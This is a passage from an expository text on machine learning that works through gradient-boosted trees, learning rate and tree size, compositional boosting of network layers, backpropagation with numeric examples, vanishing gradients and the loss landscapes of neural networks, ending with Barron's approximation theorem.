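The five points from the earlier sections have labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so boosting starts at their mean, 0.6. The residuals are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, and their squares add up to 3.2. A tree with one split can divide the points in four places. From left to right, these splits would reduce the sum of squares to 2.75, 2, 0.5 and 0.75, so the first tree uses the third split, between inputs 2 and 3. Its leaf values are −0.6 and 0.9, the mean residuals on each side.

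With no shrinkage, the predictions become 0, 0, 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Only the last two points still have errors, −0.5 and 0.5. The second tree splits between 3 and 4, with leaves −0.125 and 0.5, and reduces the sum of squares to 0.1875. It corrects the prediction at x = 4, but its left leaf also covers the first three points, which were already exact, and moves their predictions to −0.125. A third tree splits between 2 and 3 again and returns those three predictions to 0.

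| x | y | Start | 1 tree | 2 trees | 3 trees | 10 trees, ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Sum of squared residuals | | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

From here on, each tree multiplies the sum of squares by 3/8, so the sum approaches zero but never reaches it. Yet two steps of height 1, at 2.5 and 3.5, would fit all five points exactly. The first tree made its step 1.5 high because there was no second step yet, and later trees can only offset the extra 0.5.

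With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree has the same split, but the algorithm adds only −0.06 and 0.09, so the sum of squares falls to 2.69 instead of 0.5. The second tree repeats the split, and the third splits between 3 and 4. The sum of squares takes seventeen trees to fall below the 0.1875 that two full-sized trees reached. But after ten small trees the two steps are better proportioned, with heights of 0.64 and 0.49, which are much closer to equal than the 1.5 and 0.625 after two full-sized trees.

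The result is a staircase at either learning rate. It stays flat beyond x = 4, while the hinge (x − 2)₊ keeps rising. To see how much the steps reduce accuracy on smooth functions, Friedman compared boosted trees with MARS, a method that uses the labels to choose the knots of hinge functions. Their average absolute errors were similar over the 100 functions, and each method clearly beat the other on some of them.

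### Learning rate and number of trees

Training loss keeps falling as boosting adds trees, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop. Friedman simulated 5,000 noisy examples with ten inputs and fitted trees with 11 leaves. The errors below are averages on new data, relative to the error of the best constant prediction.

| Learning rate | Best number of trees | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.48 |
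| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 |

Shrinkage cut the error by a third, but learning rates below 0.125 only added computation. Scaling down the finished model gave at best a marginal improvement because, unlike shrinking each step, it doesn't change which trees come next. Friedman called the success of shrinkage a mystery at the time. He advised using as many trees as computation allows and then setting the learning rate so that validation error is lowest near that number of trees.

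The best stopping point also depends on how error is measured. In the same simulation with two classes and no shrinkage, the likelihood-based loss was lowest after 20 trees, while the share of wrong classifications was lowest after 436. The trees added in between made the predicted probabilities worse without harming the choice of class, so someone who needs the probabilities should stop much earlier.

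### Tree size

The size of the trees limits how many inputs can interact, and adding more trees does not raise that limit. A tree with two leaves uses only one input, so a sum of such trees is an additive model and cannot fit XOR. A tree with J leaves can combine at most J − 1 inputs. If depth is limited instead, to D splits on the path to any leaf, a tree can combine at most D inputs in one term.

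Friedman tried five sizes on the 100 random functions, most of which involved interactions:

| Leaves per tree | Average excess over the lowest error | Times best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 8 |
| 3 | 16.4% | 2 |
| 6 | 2.4% | 30 |
| 11 | 2.2% | 31 |
| 21 | 3.7% | 29 |

Two-leaf trees did badly on average but did best on eight functions, presumably those with weak interactions. The larger sizes differed little. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) found that deeper trees also followed the gradient more closely, in experiments on 10,000 examples from a particle physics data set. Trees of every depth followed it less closely in later rounds, as the remaining errors became harder to fit.

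A poor setting usually shows in the validation loss:

| Setting | Sign that it is too small | Sign that it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves per tree | the loss levels off, and larger trees lower it | training loss falls fast, but smaller trees give a lower validation loss |
| Learning rate | the loss is still falling when the computing budget runs out | the loss reaches its minimum within a few trees, and a smaller rate gives a lower minimum |
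| Number of trees | the loss is still falling at the last tree | the loss is rising while training loss keeps falling |

### What greedy fitting gains and gives up

Boosting avoids the trouble that the Gaussian kernel had with 20 irrelevant inputs because it uses the labels to choose each tree's splits. The algorithm tries every input and splits on whichever one reduces the error most, so irrelevant inputs receive few splits.

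Ideally, an algorithm would choose the splits and leaf values of all the trees together. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, in the documentation for the widely used boosting program XGBoost, calls this intractable, which is why the program fixes the existing trees and adds one at a time. It solves a small problem well at each step, but the result is not guaranteed to be the best sum of that many trees.

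In *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit*, Klusowski and Siegel (2023) studied an idealised form of boosting that adds the best possible new term in each round and never readjusts the old ones. In the worst case, its error falls only as n^(−0.182), where n is the number of terms, compared with n^(−1/2) for greedy methods that readjust earlier weights. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many terms with readjustment and some 300,000 times as many without it. The worst case uses an artificial set of basis functions, and on the five points the error falls much faster. Klusowski and Siegel also prove that any amount of shrinkage improves the worst-case rate, which helps explain Friedman's mystery.

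Greedy choice also causes trouble inside each tree. Neither XOR input helps on its own, so no first split reduces the error, although splitting on both inputs removes it entirely. With many irrelevant inputs, the algorithm has no basis for choosing x₁ or x₂ over the rest. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove that for independent binary inputs, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. The result covers single trees, random forests and other ensembles of greedily grown trees. An exhaustive search over all trees would need a number of examples proportional only to log d, but is computationally infeasible.

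Greedy trees do well when interactions build up gradually. With inputs coded as ±1, they can learn x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ by finding x₁ and x₂ first, because each has an effect of its own, and the product then adds only one new input. For nearly all choices of coefficients in such functions, about log d examples are enough. If the effect of x₁ shrinks to αx₁, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit. Real data seldom contain a perfect XOR, so the difficulty in practice depends on how weak the separate effects are.

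Joint training can do better. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer, trained on all its weights together, can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. But the outcome depends on how the network is trained, since very wide networks trained with very small steps, for a number of steps proportional to d, fail on the same kinds of function as greedy trees.

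The last limitation is that every boosted tree splits on the original inputs and can't use another tree's output. If the label depends on a complicated function of x₁ + x₂, a network can compute the sum once and reuse it in later layers, while each tree has to approximate the sum again with splits on x₁ and x₂.

### Boosting by composition

Boosting can add hidden units or small neural networks instead of trees. *Sequential Training of Neural Networks with Gradient Boosting* (Emami and Martínez-Muñoz, 2019) builds a network with one hidden layer by adding a few hidden units at a time, fitting each group to the current errors. The resulting network predicted about as well as networks trained as a whole. *Gradient Boosting Neural Networks* (Badirli, Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2020) gives each new small network the hidden features of the previous one as extra inputs, but the prediction is still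 a weighted sum of all the networks' outputs.

Suggala, Liu and Ravikumar (2020), in *Generalized Boosting*, replaced the boosted sum of predictions with a boosted set of features. Their model predicts with Wφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features and W holds the output weights. Additive boosting would extend the features with a new function of the original input:

φₜ(x) = φₜ₋₁(x) + gₜ(x)

Compositional boosting applies the new function to the existing features:

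φₜ(x) = φₜ₋₁(x) + gₜ(φₜ₋₁(x))

Each gₜ is a small network layer. The algorithm fits it together with W, freezes it, and moves on to the next. The result is a residual network, a deep network in which each layer adds its output to its input. Nitanda and Suzuki had already built such networks layer by layer in *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception* (2018), and found that smaller learning rates generalised better, as with boosted trees.

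Freezing layers is riskier than freezing trees. If an early layer in an XOR network passes on only ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), later layers receive 0 for both (0,0) and (0,1) and cannot separate them, even though their labels differ. In a sum of trees, a later tree can still use x₁ and x₂. Suggala and colleagues tried two remedies. The "dense" version gives each new layer a weighted combination of all earlier features and adds a new function of the original input. The "complex" version makes each new layer wider than the last.

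The comparison used simulated data, images and tables. The simulated task has 32 inputs and two classes, separated by a degree-nine polynomial. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and the rotated digits have pictures in the background. The forest data set is a table of measurements used to predict the type of tree cover. The results below are percentages of correct answers on test data.

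| Method | Simulated | CIFAR-10 | Rotated digits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 50.1 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 97.5 |
| Additive boosting of layers | 73.1 | 74.3 | 54.3 | 93.1 |
| Compositional boosting, plain | 82.5 | 81.9 | 73.2 | 95.6 |
| Compositional boosting, dense | 95.7 | 82.3 | 73.1 | 96.3 |
| Compositional boosting, complex | 82.5 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 95.9 |
| Joint training of all layers | 99.1 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 96.9 |

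The second and third rows give the closest comparison between adding and composing, since both methods use the same kind of layer and train it greedily. Composition scored 7.6 points higher than the additive method on CIFAR-10 and 18.9 points higher on the rotated digits, even though the additive method was allowed wider layers. Joint training scored 4.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 than the best greedy result, which shows how much freezing the layers hurt performance. Boosted trees beat every network on forest cover, but comparing them with the networks on images is less informative because the networks used convolutions and the trees worked on raw pixels.

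Trees can also be composed, although they have no derivative to pass back through them. Feng, Yu and Zhou (2018), in *Multi-Layered Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, stacked layers of boosted trees and trained additional trees to map each layer's outputs back to its inputs, which provided training targets for the lower layers. Accuracy in predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 rose from 87.2% for XGBoost to 87.4%. On a small protein data set it rose from 59.4% to 59.5%, a gain far smaller than the variation between test splits. *Learning Multi-Layered GBDT Via Back Propagation* (2021) later introduced a way to pass gradient information through such layers.

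More recent work has looked for cases where training layers greedily is good enough. In *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025) use random hidden units in each layer and fit only the linear maps around them, which makes adding a layer a convex problem. On tabular classification data sets with at most 5,000 examples each, the method averaged 85.3% accuracy, the same as XGBoost. Jointly trained residual networks averaged 85.1% and took eight times as long to fit as the boosted model. On three of four larger data sets, which had roughly 100,000 to 500,000 examples each, the jointly trained networks overtook the method as the training data grew.

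Width also matters. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks without labels by requiring two altered copies of a picture to produce similar features, then tested how well the features separated the CIFAR-10 categories. In narrow networks, joint training was clearly better. Making a four-layer network 32 times as wide raised accuracy by 14.8 points with greedy training and 8.0 with joint training, and greedy training finished ahead in all three runs. Part of this lead arose because joint training lost accuracy late in training. In one run its accuracy peaked at 77.4% and ended at 75.4%, while greedy training reached 78.3% and stayed near it. With eight layers, greedy training almost matched joint training at the greatest width tested, but joint training still had the higher peak accuracy.

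## Training a composed network: the chain rule and backpropagation

Training all the layers of a network together means adjusting weights that affect the output only through other layers. Gradient descent does this in small steps. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new value = old value − η × derivative

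The step size η is the learning rate. The hard part is computing the derivatives, because a network may have millions of parameters or more. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives with one forward pass through the network and one backward pass.

### Moving a knot

One hidden unit is enough to fit the five points:

f(x) = a·ReLU(x − c)

Here a is an output weight, like β in a regression, and c is the position of the knot. The exact fit has a = 1 and c = 2. Suppose training starts from a = 1 and c = 1, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. The predictions are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the errors f(x) − y are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the loss is 1.5.

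The derivative for a is the sum of each error times the value of the hinge, 1·1 + 1·2 + 1·3 = 6. A regression weight has the same kind of derivative. The knot is inside the ReLU, so its derivative needs the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along the way:

∂f/∂c = a × ReLU′(x − c) × (−1)

The slope ReLU′ is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The unit is active only for the points at 2, 3 and 4. Each of these has an error of 1 and contributes −1, so the derivative with respect to c is −3.

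With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes a to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and c to 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The loss falls to about 0.51.

| Step | a | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.26 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.097 |

The first step changes a too much, and the second corrects most of the overshoot while moving the knot slightly back. The knot then moves steadily towards 2, though slowly, because a line that starts too early and rises too gently still passes fairly close to the points. Near the solution, each step closes about 8% of the remaining distance.

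In the regression with knots at 1 and 3, no choice of weights could move a bend to 2. In the network, training moves the bend to fit the labels. Shifting a hinge changes the prediction at every active point, so the prediction has a useful derivative with respect to the hinge's position. Training can follow that derivative, whereas boosting had to search for its splits.

### The backward pass

A network with two hidden layers computes its prediction in five steps:

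z₁ = W₁x + b₁

h₁ = σ(z₁)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂

h₂ = σ(z₂)

f = W₃h₂ + b₃

This is the forward pass. The computer stores x, z₁, h₁, z₂ and h₂ because the backward pass uses them. For one example with a single output, we use the loss ½(f − y)².

Let δ stand for the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's weighted sums. At the output it is simply the error:

δ₃ = f − y

The values h₂ affect the loss only through f, and they do so in proportion to the weights W₃. The derivative of the loss with respect to h₂ is therefore W₃ᵀδ₃. Going back through the activation function multiplies each entry by the slope σ′ at that unit, and the same two operations lead back through the layer before:

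δ₂ = (W₃ᵀδ₃) ⊙ σ′(z₂)

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ σ′(z₁)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A deeper network repeats this line once for each further layer. Each weight multiplies one incoming value, so its derivative is the δ of the unit it leads to times that value:

∂L/∂W₃ = δ₃h₂ᵀ, ∂L/∂W₂ = δ₂h₁ᵀ, ∂L/∂W₁ = δ₁xᵀ

A constant b works like a weight on an input of 1, so its derivative is δ itself.

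For example, take x = 3 with label 1. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x − 1) and q = ReLU(2 − x), the second computes r = ReLU(p + 2q − 1) and s = ReLU(0.5p + q + 1), and the output is 2r + 0.5s.

| Quantity | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | −1 |
| h₁ (p and q) | 2 | 0 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ (r and s) | 1 | 2 |
| δ₂ | 4 | 1 |
| W₂ᵀδ₂ | 4.5 | 9 |
| δ₁ | 4.5 | 0 |

The prediction is 3, so the error δ₃ is 2 and the loss is 2. Multiplying the error by the output weights 2 and 0.5 gives δ₂. The second unit of the first layer is inactive, so its slope of 0 turns the 9 passed back to it into 0, and this example doesn't change its weights. The derivative for the first unit's weight on x is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. As a check, raising that weight from 1 to 1.001 raises the loss from 2 to 2.01352, or 13.52 per unit of change.

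A weighted sum of fixed basis functions is just as easy to differentiate, and gradient descent can fit one too. The derivative with respect to W₃ is the same as in regression, error times feature value. Composition puts the other parameters inside further functions, and the chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to them.

Programmers rarely write the backward pass themselves. *Neural Networks* explains that the software library PyTorch records the operations of the forward pass as a graph and then works through the graph in reverse. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of all the data and takes a step after every batch.

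### What the gradient costs

A weight matrix with m rows and k columns requires mk multiplications in the forward pass. The backward pass takes mk multiplications to send δ back a layer and another mk to compute the weight derivatives. Computing the prediction and all its derivatives therefore takes about three times as much computation as the prediction alone.

The multiple depends on how operations are counted. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, also gets exactly three for calculations made of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a usual figure of two to three and an upper limit of six, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five. The multiple does not grow with the number of parameters. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How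 to Look Inside the Black Box*, state the theorem behind this: for a fixed list of elementary operations, one constant bounds the multiple for every program built from them, whatever its size or structure.

An alternative to backpropagation is to change each parameter slightly in turn, rerun the network and measure the change in the loss. With n parameters that takes n + 1 forward passes. If one pass takes a millisecond and the network has a million weights, a single gradient takes almost 17 minutes, compared with about 3 milliseconds for backpropagation. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the result is also inexact, because a large change approximates the slope poorly and a tiny one loses accuracy to rounding. Programmers still use the method on a few weights to check that a backward pass is correct.

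Backpropagation saves computation by reusing intermediate results. A change in an input can reach the output along many paths, and its total effect is the sum of the effects along all of them. A network with five hidden layers of 100 units has 100⁵, or 10 billion, paths from each input to the output. At each unit, the backward pass adds up the contributions from later layers and reuses that sum for earlier layers, so it doesn't have to compute each path separately.

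Working backwards is efficient because a network has many parameters and only one loss. Carrying derivatives forwards from a parameter to the output requires a separate pass for each parameter. Griewank notes that working backwards loses this advantage for functions with many outputs, where the computation it requires grows with the number of outputs.

The stored values take up memory in proportion to the number of operations. A common remedy is checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest. With 100 layers, for instance, the computer can keep every tenth layer's values and recompute the others ten layers at a time during the backward pass. It then holds about 20 layers' values at once instead of 100, but does roughly one extra forward pass of computation.

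ReLU has no derivative at zero, and software usually takes the slope there to be 0, so backpropagation can return a wrong derivative. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t everywhere, so its slope is 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at t = 0. Such points seldom come up in practice. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a result by Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels that the returned values are still consistent enough for proofs that stochastic gradient descent converges.

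### Rounding errors and family trees

Several people discovered the method independently. Griewank traces one origin to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors in the middle of a long calculation affect the result, and this effect depends on the same derivatives δ. The work appeared in English in 1976, but he did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention.

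*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network trained by backpropagation to recognise whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. As with XOR, no single input gives any evidence of the answer. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned the task using two hidden units. Each unit gave mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4 across the three pairs of positions, so the inputs from any other row did not cancel.

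A second network learned facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunt is. The input identified each of the 24 people only by a separate unit. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered the other four correctly. Its hidden units had learned features that nobody had supplied: one distinguished the English family from the Italian one, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

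### Gradients that vanish, explode or stop

The backward pass multiplies δ by weights and slopes at every layer, and long products tend to become very small or very large. In a chain with one unit per layer, the derivative of the last unit's output with respect to the first weighted sum is the product of every unit's slope σ′(z) and the weight on every connection between units.

The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, twenty layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², so the first layer hardly learns. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they can push z far from zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat. At z = 5 its slope is only 0.007. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem. If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5, twenty layers multiply it by more than 3,000, and a single step can ruin the weights.

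A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 when it is active, so it does not weaken the gradient, and a slope of 0 when it is inactive. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that inactive units can still block the gradient. A unit that is inactive for every training example is dead. This happens in the five-point fit when training starts at c = 5. All predictions are 0, the loss is 2.5, and the derivatives with respect to a and c are both 0, so neither parameter ever changes.

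Training can also kill a unit that starts out well. From a = 1 and c = 1, a step with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 gives a = −2 and c = 2.5 and raises the loss from 1.5 to 14.5. The next step moves the knot to 9.5, beyond all the data. The loss drops to 2.5 and stays there, because the unit's derivative is now zero at every data point. Some networks use a "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope below zero, so that the derivative does not vanish completely.

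**The scale of the starting weights.** Initial weights have to be random, because hidden units with identical weights receive identical derivatives and remain copies of each other. The size of the weights matters too. If a unit adds up n inputs using independent random weights with mean zero and variance s², the mean square of its weighted sum is ns² times the mean square of its inputs. ReLU sets about half of these sums to zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square by ns²/2, and choosing s² = 2/n makes this factor 1. With s² = 1/n the factor is 1/2, and the mean square falls about a millionfold over 20 layers. The choice 2/n is called He initialisation, after Kaiming He. Xavier initialisation, with variance 1/n, serves the same purpose for tanh, an S-shaped activation with a slope of 1 at zero. Similar reasoning applies to the derivatives passed backwards.

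**Normalisation.** Training changes the weights, so good starting weights do not stay good. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalisation does the same for each unit across a batch of examples. *ANCRe* (2026) cites work in which careful initialisation reproduced some of the early benefits of normalisation, so normalisation may not be strictly necessary.

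**Skip connections.** In a residual network, the term hₗ in each layer's formula is a skip connection:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + g(hₗ)

For a single unit, the derivative of a residual layer is 1 + g′ instead of g′. If g′ is 0.01 at every layer, twenty ordinary layers multiply the error signal by 10⁻⁴⁰, while twenty residual layers multiply it by 1.22. Adding the input to g's output gives the signal a direct route back, alongside the routes through g. Residual layers can still shrink the signal, though. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* gives the example g′ = −0.5, where each layer halves it.

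*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) credits residual architectures with largely solving the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients, but notes that very deep networks may make poor use of their depth. The problem can also return if normalisation interferes with the skip connections. The original transformer, on which today's language models are based, normalised each layer after adding the skip connection, so the direct route also passed through the normalisation. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes how this can weaken gradients. If a layer's output is uncorrelated with its input and has the same variance, their sum has twice the variance. Normalisation then divides the sum by √2, and over 20 such steps the direct route shrinks the signal about a thousandfold. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) reports that deep networks of this kind are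 highly sensitive to the learning rate and to warmup, the practice of starting with very small steps. Normalising only the input to g keeps the normalisation off the direct route.

Most of these faults show up if one records the size of the derivatives and the activity of the units for each layer:

| Fault | How it shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | derivatives shrink from layer to layer towards the input, and early weights stay near their starting values | ReLU, a suitable initial scale, skip connections |
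| Exploding gradients | derivatives grow towards the input, and the loss jumps or becomes too large to store | smaller initial weights, normalisation, a cap on the length of the gradient |
| Dead units | a unit outputs 0 for every example | a lower learning rate, a leaky ReLU |
| Duplicate units | units in a layer have identical outputs throughout training | random starting weights |
| Learning rate too high | the loss rises or swings from step to step | smaller steps, warmup |
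| Learning rate too low | the loss falls smoothly but very slowly | larger steps |

A simple test is to train on a handful of examples. A reasonably large network should fit them almost perfectly, so if it fails, the problem is probably in the training rather than the data or the size of the network.

### What least squares guaranteed

Even when gradients have a sensible size, gradient descent lacks three guarantees that held for a sum of fixed basis functions.

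The loss is no longer convex. With a = 1, the loss on the five points is 0 at c = 2 and 2.5 at c = 5. A convex loss would be at most 1.25 at the midpoint, c = 3.5, but the loss there is 1.625. Beyond c = 4 the loss is flat, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move toward the better solution at c = 2.

The result also depends on the starting point and the learning rate. Least squares needs no starting point, but the single hinge reaches a perfect fit from one start and stays at a loss of 2.5 from another. Looney therefore used ten random starts for the sigmoids.

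Finally, the best-fitting weights are not unique. Doubling the weights and constant inside a ReLU unit and halving its output weight leaves every prediction unchanged, as does reordering the hidden units. Networks with equally low loss can also compute different functions. With two hidden units, 2·ReLU(x − 2.5) − ReLU(x − 3) fits all five points exactly, just like ReLU(x − 2), but at x = 2.5 it predicts 0 while ReLU(x − 2) predicts 0.5. Least squares can also have many solutions, but they form a single flat region.

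### The reply from very wide networks

Theorists have recovered some of these guarantees for networks with very many hidden units. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 proof by Simon Du and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, gradient descent from a random start converges if the network is wide enough.

The reason is that a wide network can change its output a great deal while each weight moves very little. Suppose m hidden units each contribute to the output with a weight of about 1/√m. If all of them adjust in a helpful direction, a change of about 1/√m in each unit's inner weights is enough to change the output by about 1. With 10,000 units that is a change of 0.01. Few units then switch on or off, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights stay almost constant. The prediction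 is therefore close to its starting value plus a weighted sum:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (∂f/∂θⱼ) Δθⱼ

Here f₀ is the untrained network, Δθⱼ is the change in parameter j, and the derivatives act as fixed basis functions. The squared-error loss is then almost convex, and the network behaves like a kernel method whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is computed from those derivatives.

The guarantee returns because the network barely learns its features. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. Other proofs allow the features to change, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) object in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that these proofs give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be.

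Training a two-layer network can also be rewritten as a convex problem, as in work by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen cited in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026). For ReLU networks, the method lists every on-off pattern that a hidden unit could have across the training examples. Within one pattern the unit is linear, so the search for the right pattern becomes a search for weights. With one input, the five points allow only ten patterns. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples there can be more than 10²³, so an exact version of the method is practical only for small problems.

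### How often training gets stuck

Rumelhart and colleagues called local minima the most obvious drawback of their method, but said that in their experience networks very rarely got stuck in poor ones. They had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and they suggested that adding a few more opened paths around the barriers.

Huang and colleagues tested this idea. A fixed ReLU network with 17 hidden units, the "teacher", generates the labels, and a second network, the "student", is trained to reproduce them. A student with at least 17 units can match the teacher exactly, so if its final loss is above zero, training has failed. The inputs are random and unlimited, and the output weights are fixed at 1. The table gives the results from 10,000 random starts for each student size.

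| Student's hidden units | Runs that reached the global minimum |
|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% |
| 18 | 59.3% |
| 19 | 99.6% |

Two spare units were enough to remove almost all the failures. In a separate comparison of training methods, ordinary gradient descent with 19 units succeeded in 77.5% of runs, and training the output weights as well raised this to 99.5%. The success rate therefore depends on the details of training, but the first extra unit raised it substantially in every version.

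In a bad minimum, one or more student units point in the opposite direction to a teacher unit, and the other units have adjusted to compensate. Turning a misplaced unit around would upset that balance, so every small change increases the loss. When the student had one spare unit, minima with a single misplaced unit disappeared, but some with two or more survived. The final losses also clustered at a few levels. If repeated runs of a small network end at the same few losses, local minima are a likely cause.

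But extra width does not always remove the bad minima. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which bad minima exist at every student width from three upwards. They also proved that, with two inputs, the student has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units at any point where all the derivatives are zero and the output weights are positive. Any other student units duplicate those directions, which is why adding units can help so little.

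For teachers whose directions lie in a single plane and whose output weights are positive, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that adding a linear term from the input directly to the output removes every bad minimum with non-negative output weights, provided the student is at least as wide as the teacher. This works because ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so the linear term can account for the z/2 parts and the hidden units only have to match the rest. Rumelhart and colleagues were right that extra connections can help, but it matters where they go. The proof shows that bad minima exist without the linear term, but it doesn't show how often training ends in one.

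Evidence from networks with a practical purpose mostly suggests that training avoids bad minima. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examined small networks trained to satisfy physical equations. With two hidden layers of 20 or 5 units, none of the runs got stuck in a bad minimum, though there were just ten runs for each combination of network, training objective and method. Ordinary gradient descent stopped at a slightly higher loss than Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each parameter, probably because the loss was very flat near the solution. For large networks the evidence is more indirect. Many reach a training loss close to zero, and since the loss cannot be negative, it must be close to the global minimum, but this does not show how accurate the networks are on new data.

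Training can also fail without any bad minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which compose products of their inputs instead of activation functions. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, they proved that when such a network can represent the target, every local minimum that meets a condition on the size of the weights is global. These networks can represent parity, the extension of XOR to n inputs, which equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Yet gradient descent cannot efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, in these networks or in ordinary ones.

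Furman and colleagues trace the difficulty to saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays flat in others. For parity on n inputs, one saddle point corresponds to a half-learned solution. The loss around it is very flat, falling only with the distance raised to a power of at least n/2. With 20 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁰. On a plot of the training loss, this is hard to distinguish from a minimum.

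## What learned basis functions can do that fixed ones cannot

Training a network's inner weights gives up the guarantees of least squares, so learned basis functions should offer some advantage in return. The best-known theorem about networks, the universal approximation theorem, doesn't settle whether they do. In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy, given enough units.

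With one input, this works because a sigmoid with a very large inner weight is almost a step, and enough small steps can approximate any continuous curve. But polynomials and splines are universal as well, and Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) note in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that networks with a frozen random hidden layer are too. The theorem also puts no limit on how many terms a good approximation may need, so even a spline with ten pieces on each of 20 axes, which has 10²⁰ product terms, counts towards universality. To compare the methods, we need to know how fast the error falls as we add terms.

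### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, answered this for functions that do not oscillate too much. The Fourier transform breaks a function f into waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, which gives its direction and how fast it oscillates, and an amplitude |f̂(ω)|. Barron's condition is that the following quantity is finite:

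C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

This adds up frequency times amplitude over all the waves. A wave with twice the frequency and half the amplitude contributes the same amount.

For every such function and every n, there is a network with one hidden layer of n sigmoids whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most

(2rC)²/n

The bound holds for any distribution of inputs on the ball. Using ten times as many units reduces the bound to a tenth, whether there are 2 input variables or 200.

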